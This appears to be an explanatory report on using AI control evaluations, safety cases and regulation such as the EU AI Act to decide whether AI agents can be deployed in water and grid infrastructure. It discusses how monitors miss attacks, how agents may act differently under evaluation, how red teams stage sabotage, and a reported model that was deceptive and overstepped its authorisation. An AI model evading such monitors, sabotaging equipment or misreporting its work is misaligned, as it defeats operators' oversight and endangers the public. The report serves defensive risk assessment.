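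The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before anyone notices. They want operators to set minimum performance levels and return the plant to conventional automation or manual control if the AI falls below them. They also want operators to have a plan for bypassing or replacing the AI, and staff who can still run the equipment without it.

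The agencies are most definite about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can make up facts. A good score on a control evaluation would not address this objection, since an honest model can still make mistakes such as misreading a pressure gauge.

The water company also has no ready-made standard to hold its vendor to. The agencies say that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

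### Advice on AI agents

In May 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which is specifically about agents. They wrote it partly for critical infrastructure, although it mainly concerns IT. They advise that "organisations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

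Writing routine reports is the job in the vendor's offer that best fits this description. Managing cloud servers is harder to call non-sensitive, because the agent could reach the security logs. In one of the agencies' own scenarios, somebody asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it and it doesn't check whether that person has the authority to ask.

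The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs. These measures would probably prevent much of the harm the water company wanted a control evaluation to test for, without relying on a monitor to detect it.

The agencies also recommend regular assessments of whether an agent can bypass safeguards, including "guardrails, monitors, human-in-the-loop processes and input filters". They say vendors and operators should use the results to check and improve their controls. This closely resembles a control evaluation. But they give no procedure, acceptable failure rate or limit on false alarms, so two companies could follow the advice and produce results that nobody could compare.

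The agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Test results may also depend on small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The agencies therefore advise organisations to give an agent little access at first, expand it gradually while continuing to evaluate the agent, and withdraw it after failures.

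### Which infrastructure AI does the EU count as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act, which is binding, allows high-risk AI but imposes extra duties on the companies that make and use it. The high-risk list includes AI intended as a "safety component" in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. AI in some products, such as railway equipment, may also count as high-risk under a separate part of the Act.

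The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this list narrowly. AI in infrastructure counts only if a member state has formally identified the organisation using it as critical. The Commission leaves out AI used solely for cyber security, and safety components in nuclear energy production. Its examples include:

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
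|---|---|---|
| Water and gas | An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Predicting maintenance on a gas pipeline that has independent safety systems |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Managing trouble tickets |

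The water company's agent would mostly fall outside the high-risk rules, because writing reports doesn't protect anyone from physical harm and managing ordinary cloud servers probably doesn't either. The rules would therefore not address the company's concern about disabled security logs.

It is less clear whether maintenance planning counts as high-risk. The Commission includes AI that detects the need for maintenance if skipping the work could directly lead to physical harm. It excludes the gas pipeline tool because other safety systems would keep working without it. The company would have to find out whether anything else would catch a worn valve that the agent missed. Neither having a person approve the agent's plans nor dividing one high-risk job among several agents would by itself take the agent off the high-risk list.

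In July 2026, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition excludes AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience or optimising performance, but includes any system "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety".

Suppose an agent runs water pumps when electricity is cheapest. The Commission's draft, which predates the Act's amendment, would probably exclude the agent because its purpose is to save money. The amended Act appears to include it if a failure could burst a water main or leave a hospital without water. The draft also excludes a forecasting tool, even though the Commission accepts that the tool's errors could affect grid stability.

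The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the European Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. Those won't be binding either, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until the guidelines settle the question, a utility would be safer treating an agent that can move water as high-risk, whatever purpose the vendor states.

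### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act places most duties on the "provider", usually the company that sells the AI system under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce the system's risks, and test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and write technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance. For infrastructure, the provider normally assesses compliance itself, without an outside body.

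The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the "deployer", has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs.

A provider could use a control evaluation as part of its required testing, for example to show that a monitor catches attempts to disable an alarm. The Act gives such a result no special status and sets no maximum rate of undetected sabotage, so a provider could set itself an easy threshold, even if it did so before testing.

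These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure uses on the high-risk list, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* attributes the delay to missing standards and guidelines, and to national supervisors that were not yet ready. Existing laws on cyber security, resilience and energy apply in the meantime. Systems already on the market when the new duties start generally have to meet them only after a significant change in design. A utility that installs an AI system in 2027 could therefore use it for years without having to meet the high-risk rules.

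### NIST's planned profile and nuclear licensing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines a version, or profile, for critical infrastructure that would cover office IT, operational technology and industrial control systems. NIST was still developing this profile in April 2026, when it invited operators to help shape it. According to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the profile will describe practices for operators to consider. It could therefore recommend control evaluations, but it would not require operators to run them.

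Nuclear regulators have much more power, because nobody can operate a reactor without their permission. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation attaches conditions to each site licence that require the operator to justify the plant's safety in a safety case and to grade proposed modifications by how seriously they could affect safety. The regulator can require the operator to get its agreement before making the most significant modifications.

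An AI system that could affect reactor protection would have to go through this process, however well it had done in the vendor's tests. The licence conditions neither require nor rule out a control evaluation. The operator could submit one as evidence, but would first have to establish how reliable the AI needs to be. Engineers could test Sizewell B's software because its requirement was a specific number, but nobody can test a general promise that an agent is safe in this way. The operator remains responsible for the safety argument even if a supplier ran all the tests.

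### Who has to supply the evidence?

No single company can produce all the evidence needed for a control evaluation of a working plant. The model's developer knows how the model was trained and can remove its refusals for a test. The vendor, or an integrator working for it, combines the model with tools and a monitor. The operator knows the plant and its staff.

| Question | Who can best answer it | What they need from others |
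|---|---|---|
| How good is the model at attacking safeguards? | Model developer | A description of the safeguards and the harms that matter |
| Does the monitor catch the agent's attacks? | Vendor or integrator | A version of the model that will carry out attacks |
| Do the safeguards work on the company's own network? | Operator | The same agent and monitor, with permission to attack them in an isolated copy |
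| Can staff respond in time and run the plant by hand? | Operator | Realistic alarms and response times |

The May 2026 guidance divides the work similarly. Most of its advice on red-teaming and sandbox testing is for developers and vendors. Its advice on gradual deployment, and on checking whether agents can bypass safeguards, is for vendors and operators.

Under EU rules, the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give. The law exempts free and open-source components, but not general-purpose AI models, so a provider that builds an agent on an open language model can't assume the exemption applies.

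A water company could also become a provider. If it buys an office agent and decides to use it to prevent dangerous pressure in the pipes, this change of purpose makes the agent high-risk and the company takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor must then share documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

However, the vendor has no duty to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its product into a high-risk system. Such a clause in the sales contract could leave the water company with a provider's duties but no right to the evidence it needs to meet them. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, asked the Commission to clarify whether a company that uses its own high-risk AI internally is both provider and deployer, and what counts as a "substantial modification".

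The company can reduce this problem by making compliance with the high-risk rules a condition of purchase, even if those rules don't apply. The Commission notes that a critical organisation can do this without revealing that the government has designated it as critical.

### What an operator cannot test alone

A vendor that runs the model in its own cloud can replace it without visibly changing the product. The water company might test an agent in March and be using another model in April. The company could repeat a fixed set of tasks every day to look for changes, but a small set would miss most rare faults. If an update made the agent fail one task in 100, the company would need about 300 independent tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

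The December 2025 guide advises operators to demand details of a product's AI features, where its models run, and any sign that the AI gives bad advice or takes inappropriate actions. It also recommends that operators be able to switch AI features on and off. The list does not include advance notice of model updates, so the company should add that to the contract, along with the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

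The May 2026 guidance suggests that agents should prove cryptographically that they are running the expected, unmodified code. This could help the company detect an unannounced change if the proof covers the model and the monitor as well as the surrounding software. The company can't add such a proof to a model in someone else's cloud, so the vendor would have to build it in.

Attack tests also depend on the vendor's cooperation. The version of a model that ordinary customers get may refuse to attack anything, in which case the developer has to provide a version that will, or run the attacks itself on a copy of the company's setup. The company may also need the monitor's suspicion scores and alarm threshold, which a vendor could regard as trade secrets. Without them, the company can count the alarms but can't tell how close the monitor came to missing an attack.

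## Can a passed test justify deployment?

A passed control evaluation can support a decision to deploy an AI agent, but it isn't enough on its own. The water company also needs to know what the agent could damage if the safeguards failed, what else would limit the damage, and whether staff could manage without the agent. Engineers in hazardous industries combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and place.

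### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which began using them formally in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to offshore energy, military aircraft, cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts that people can trust, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

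Suppose the water company claims that its agent can't erase the logs of who did what on its servers. It might argue that the agent's account has no permission to change the logs, that the server copies every entry to a machine the agent can't reach, and that a monitor raises an alarm if the agent tries anyway. Its evidence could be the permission settings, an exercise in which its own engineers tried to erase entries, and a control evaluation, which supports only the part about the monitor. Even if the monitor missed a quarter of the attempts, the company's claim could still be true, because the copies would survive.

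Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing the system and update it until the system leaves service. They list the hazards, remove those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain, the usual standard is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop when reducing the risk further would cost grossly more than it was worth.

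Companies can also misuse safety cases by writing them to justify decisions they have already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety".

### The dispute over safety cases for AI

Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four kinds of argument: the AI is unable to cause unacceptable harm, control measures would prevent it from doing so, it is trustworthy, or a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. They expected developers to move through these in order as models became more capable. A control argument has to show that the measures restrict the AI and that neither the AI nor its users can get around them to cause unacceptable harm. A control evaluation provides evidence about whether the AI could get around the measures.

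In March 2026, Feakins, Habli and Morgan argued that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases mostly begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds no serious problem, and concludes that it is safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their engines, for instance against bird strikes, but the tests are one step among many, and a lack of crashes in testing would not be enough for them to consider an engine safe. They base that judgment on the decisions they made throughout its design.

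Feakins and colleagues also object that some of this work defines harm too narrowly. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A two-day loss of a town's water supply would probably fall well below that threshold, so a safety case based on it could leave out most of what a water company worries about.

Another of their examples is a published template that cites evidence for a claim about cyberattacks without explaining why the evidence supports it. A vendor who claims that a system is safe because it passed ControlArena makes the same mistake.

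Some AI researchers have doubts about safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI control, thinks they harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that both criticisms apply to safety cases done badly, and that a proper one involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development and continuing to test after release.

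Lee and colleagues at CSIRO think classical safety cases fit AI poorly, because engineers design an aircraft part to a specification, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. They instead propose reusable templates for common situations, such as a model that keeps changing, or a task with no agreed right answer, where the best available comparison is with the system already in use. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that an AI agent may produce or summarise some of the evidence about its safety. It recommends that a safety case record which assumptions have changed, what remains unknown, and which events would invalidate the argument.

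The critique persuasively describes what is missing, but a utility can act on only part of it. The water company can't change how the developer trained the model, and nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training decisions as reliably as engineers can trace an engine's behaviour to its design. The case for deploying AI therefore has to rely more on testing than the case for an engine does. But the company controls the agent's permissions, the equipment around it and the training of its own staff, and it can apply the traditional method to all of these.

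### Five premises between a pass and a safe plant

Suppose a vendor shows that its safeguards kept undetected sabotage below a rate the company could tolerate. To conclude that the agent would be safe in the plant, the company has to accept at least five premises:

1. The test attacks were as strong as any that the model would make.
2. The side tasks cover the harms that matter.
3. The setting resembles the plant.
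4. The deployed model and safeguards are the ones that the vendor tested.
5. Other evidence covers failures that are not sabotage.

**Strong attacks.** Testers can support the first premise by using several kinds of attacker, including models trained to attack and human experts. Support is weak at present because scores vary so much with the attacker. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a fairly small open model produced the attacks in the AISI study where a monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23%. Once models can attack as well as human experts, testers will have no stronger attacker to use as an upper bound.

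The argument for deployment assumes that the tests cover the right harms. To check this, the company's engineers and operators can log every hazard they identify, along with the side task or other barrier that addresses it. Any hazard that nothing addresses is a gap in the argument. Support for this premise is moderate for server work, since a utility would want to prevent an AI from disabling logs, stealing credentials or opening firewalls. There is almost no support for it for physical damage, because the public control settings contain no physical equipment.

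Justifying deployment with a passed test assumes that **the test setting is realistic**. The best support for this would come from an isolated replica of the company's own network, connected to simulated equipment, and from earlier forecasts that proved correct. Even between two collections of Linux tasks, predictions were off by about 10 percentage points. Nobody has published a comparable check between a control setting and a working plant, so this is probably the weakest premise for physical operations.

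**The same system.** A company can do more to secure this premise than any other, through its contract or by running a fixed version of the model itself. Without such measures the premise is poorly supported, because the owner of an AI application often can't freeze the version it has assessed, as Lee and colleagues point out. Other parts of the system have to stay fixed too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes changes to an agent's instructions, tool descriptions, memory rules and reference documents among the updates that need testing.

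**Other failures.** An honest agent can still misread a gauge or believe a forged work order. The company can look for these failures with ordinary tasks, forged documents and supervised trials. Such tests provide fairly good evidence about common mistakes but poor evidence about rare ones. The rule of three applies to these failures as long as the tests resemble real work.

The doubts add up. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the probabilities of the five premises, and the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

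*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the five premises should be about 59% sure that all five are true if the premises are independent, and somewhere between 50% and 90% sure if they are related. The five together can't be more probable than the least likely premise, so a vendor gains little by running another thousand attacks in a setting that doesn't resemble the plant.

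If a premise is false, the plant may still be safe. The company just can't use the test to show it.

### Useful evidence or false assurance?

Control evaluations are arguably the most useful tests available for an agent capable enough to be worth buying. Such an agent is too capable for the company to argue that it couldn't cause harm, and no test can guarantee that it will stay trustworthy, but a control argument doesn't depend on either claim. Each successful attack in the test also shows the company a specific weakness to fix, and some of the fixes will prevent accidents too.

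The opposing argument is that a good score gives false assurance where a single failure is intolerable. Clymer and colleagues themselves warn of "black swans", failures too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to happen in use. Suppose the safeguards fail in one task out of 5,000. A test of 637 tasks, the number in BashArena, would have about an 88% chance of missing the problem. If the company then gave the agent 10,000 tasks in the first year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 86%, even if failures occurred at random.

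False assurance can also make other protections seem less necessary. A manager who has read that the monitor catches 99% of attacks may see less reason to pay for a second operator on the night shift.

Both sides can be right because they have different consequences in mind. A monitor that catches most attempts is very useful if the harm is a disabled log that the company can restore. But an agent that opens the wrong circuit breaker on an overloaded grid may black out a region the first time it gets past the monitor, and current testing methods can't make a monitor's score good enough to rely on in that case.

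### Why a failure is stronger evidence than a pass

A claim that safeguards will hold covers every situation the agent might meet, so one realistic counterexample can refute it, but any number of successes still leaves some situations untested. Made-up figures show how much more a failure can reveal than a pass. Suppose vendors offer 200 agents with safeguards, and half are good enough for a particular plant. Of the 100 good ones, 95 pass the test. So do 60 of the bad ones, because their weaknesses involve equipment or harms that the test left out.

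| | Good enough | Not good enough | Share that are good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 95 | 60 | 61% |
| Failed | 5 | 40 | 11% |

A pass raises the company's confidence from 50% to 61%, and a failure lowers it to 11%. If vendors learned to pass the test without fixing the underlying problems, and 90 of the bad ones passed, a pass would raise the company's confidence only to 51%.

Wrongly accepting an agent can also do more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because the agent may damage equipment that takes months to replace. A company that wrongly rejects an agent loses some time and savings, and can reconsider later.

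OpenAI made this kind of decision in September 2026, when it cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model was less lazy than before but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI could cancel the release because the model fell short of a required standard, without having to show that it would harm anyone.

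The reported problems concerned the model's own behaviour, so this was not a failed control evaluation, but the same reasoning applies. Such problems would also matter greatly in a control room, where a person approving an agent's work relies on it to stay within its instructions and report its actions accurately.

OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model of Astra's class from use inside the company. It also isolates such models more strictly and monitors everything they do, so a model that passes the evaluation still operates under safeguards.

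The company may have good reason to repeat a failed test under fairer conditions if the testers gave the attacker access that it would never have at the plant, or used a much weaker monitor than the company would buy. The vendor should report both results and explain what changed. Otherwise the company can't tell whether there was a real improvement or the vendor kept changing the test until it passed.

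### Limiting what the agent can damage

The company can also reduce its dependence on the test. A rough formula for the damage to expect in a year is

expected damage = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

Control evaluations measure how likely sabotage is to go undetected. If a better monitor reduces that probability from 26% to 5%, the expected damage falls to about a fifth of its original level. If the company instead restricts the agent to equipment that serves 500 of its 50,000 customers, and damage is proportional to the number of customers affected, the expected damage falls to a hundredth. The second reduction also doesn't depend on how good the attacker is, as long as the restriction holds.

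Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it could do. They recommend it as the default for infrastructure decisions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. The measures include read-only access, narrow permissions, human approval and a way to reverse changes. They also want to separate the part of a system that gives advice from the part that operates equipment, so that changing one setting can't give an advisory system control of equipment.

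Many of these measures are already used in ordinary security, but Thapa and colleagues consider their use with AI in infrastructure an open research problem. For example, old equipment may not support narrow permissions, and a human approver may lack the time or information to have real control.

Limits also reduce the agent's usefulness. An assistant that has to wait for approval can't react faster than the approver, and a company that reviews everything may save little work. The British standard of reasonable practicability helps in choosing limits because it takes into account what each further reduction in risk would cost. A company couldn't use a good monitor score to justify leaving an unneeded internet connection open, since disconnecting it would cost almost nothing. But it might reasonably refuse to spend millions to prevent an error that an engineer could correct in five minutes.

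### A grid assistant with three levels of authority

Suppose a grid operator buys an AI assistant like the one in the CSIRO scenario, which helps with incidents, maintenance and switching (opening and closing circuit breakers to change how power flows through the network). The operator could give the assistant one of three levels of authority.

If the assistant only reads network data and gives advice, operators still decide what to do and carry it out through their existing systems. The company needs evidence that the advice is usually right, which it can get by testing the assistant on past incidents with known outcomes. It should also plant false documents to see whether the assistant relies on them, and give operators some deliberately bad advice in a simulator to see how often they follow it.

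The last test matters because advice can cause harm too. Suppose the assistant makes 50 recommendations a day, 2% are wrong, and operators catch 80% of the wrong ones. The operators would still act on a wrong recommendation about once every five days. Existing protection equipment and operating rules therefore have to prevent one bad switching decision from causing serious damage, as they do when the mistake is entirely human.

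The network has to enforce read-only access, for example through hardware that lets data leave the control system but not enter it. Each recommendation should also show which documents it relies on, how old they are, and whether any of them contradict each other. With these limits, the company could reasonably deploy the assistant based on ordinary tests and a trial. A control evaluation would still be useful, mainly to check whether the assistant could leak confidential network data.

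**It drafts actions for approval.** The assistant writes complete switching orders, and the company's systems carry them out when an operator approves. A control evaluation becomes much more important here, but it has to test the operators rather than assume they review perfectly, because their review is the safeguard the company relies on most. The red team should have the assistant write harmful orders that look routine, mix them with honest ones, and measure how many get approved by operators with a normal workload.

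The assistant must be unable to release an order without the operator's approval, so the operator should hold the credentials for releasing orders and the assistant should have no access to them. A separate program should calculate the order's effect on the grid, using at least some measurements that the assistant can't influence. Orders should also expire when conditions change, because an order that is safe at noon may be dangerous by 6 p.m.

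Before the assistant goes live, the company can run it in shadow mode, where it drafts orders that nobody carries out. Engineers then compare the drafts with what the operators did. Six months at ten orders a day would produce about 1,800 drafts. If none were dangerous, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the rate of dangerous drafts at about 0.17% under similar conditions. But six months may include only one or two severe storms, when a bad order would do the most damage. The company would also need to test the assistant in simulated emergencies, and should probably keep it out of real ones at first.

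**It acts by itself.** At this level, the company should assume that a dangerous command will eventually get past the monitor, and ask engineers to work out the worst sequence of commands that the assistant's permissions allow. The company doesn't need proof that the monitor always works if it could tolerate the result. If it couldn't, passing the control evaluation isn't strong enough evidence to justify deployment.

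For example, suppose the company will accept one serious outage caused by the assistant every 10,000 years, and assumes that the assistant will issue one dangerous command a year. Without a monitor, the protection equipment could miss only one in 10,000 of these commands, which is the strict end of safety integrity level 3. If a monitor in front of the equipment misses 26% of attacks, and the two fail independently, the equipment could miss one in 2,600 of the commands that reach it. That is still level 3, so the company would need the same class of equipment with or without the monitor.

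Even this calculation is generous, because a hostile assistant would look for a combination of commands that the equipment was never designed to stop.

Present evidence therefore does not justify giving the assistant unlimited authority over switching, whatever its test score. The company might allow it to make small, reversible adjustments, such as changing voltage settings within a range that independent equipment enforces. The assistant must not be able to change that range or the protection settings. The company could begin with one small area and expand only after comparing the results with its forecasts. Conventional automation should take over if the assistant stops or exceeds its limits, and staff should regularly practise running the grid without the assistant.

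### When results expire

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of the safety of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond, discusses whether an earlier safety claim still holds after a system is changed. According to the review, an update can achieve its purpose without preserving safety. A new version of the grid assistant could write better switching orders and also be better at getting harmful ones approved.

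An AI system can change after a test even if the vendor doesn't update the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites research in which an agent's stored memories of particular incidents made it less safe. An assistant that remembers its work may therefore behave differently six months after passing the test.

A company should decide beforehand which events will end its reliance on a result:

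| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model | Attack tests, honest runs and a shadow trial |
| The monitor or its alarm threshold | Attack tests and false alarm rates |
| The agent's tools, permissions or connections | The list of hazards, then attack tests for any new ones |
| Its instructions, documents or memory | Tests with false documents and a set of past failures |
| Equipment or wiring at the plant | Calculations of the worst permitted commands, and checks on the replica |
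| The best available attacks | Attack tests, even if nothing at the company has changed |

The last row means that results also need an expiry date, because the company won't be told when attackers improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. An expiry date a few months ahead is therefore easier to defend than one several years away.

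Monitoring the agent in use can reveal some problems sooner, such as a rise in false alarms or in orders that operators reject. But *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how people validate AI agents, finds that most research on such monitoring covers individual safeguards and doesn't connect them to the original requirements, the simulations and the audit records. If the company can't trace an alarm to the claim it undermines in the safety case, staff may fix the immediate fault without updating the safety case.

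Repeating everything after each small update would be expensive and could delay urgent security fixes. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* suggests stricter release rules for agents with powerful tools and looser ones for assistants that only read. The grid operator could use its three levels in the same way. When the vendor issues an urgent update, the operator would install it and limit the assistant to reading and advising until the operator has repeated the tests for the higher level.
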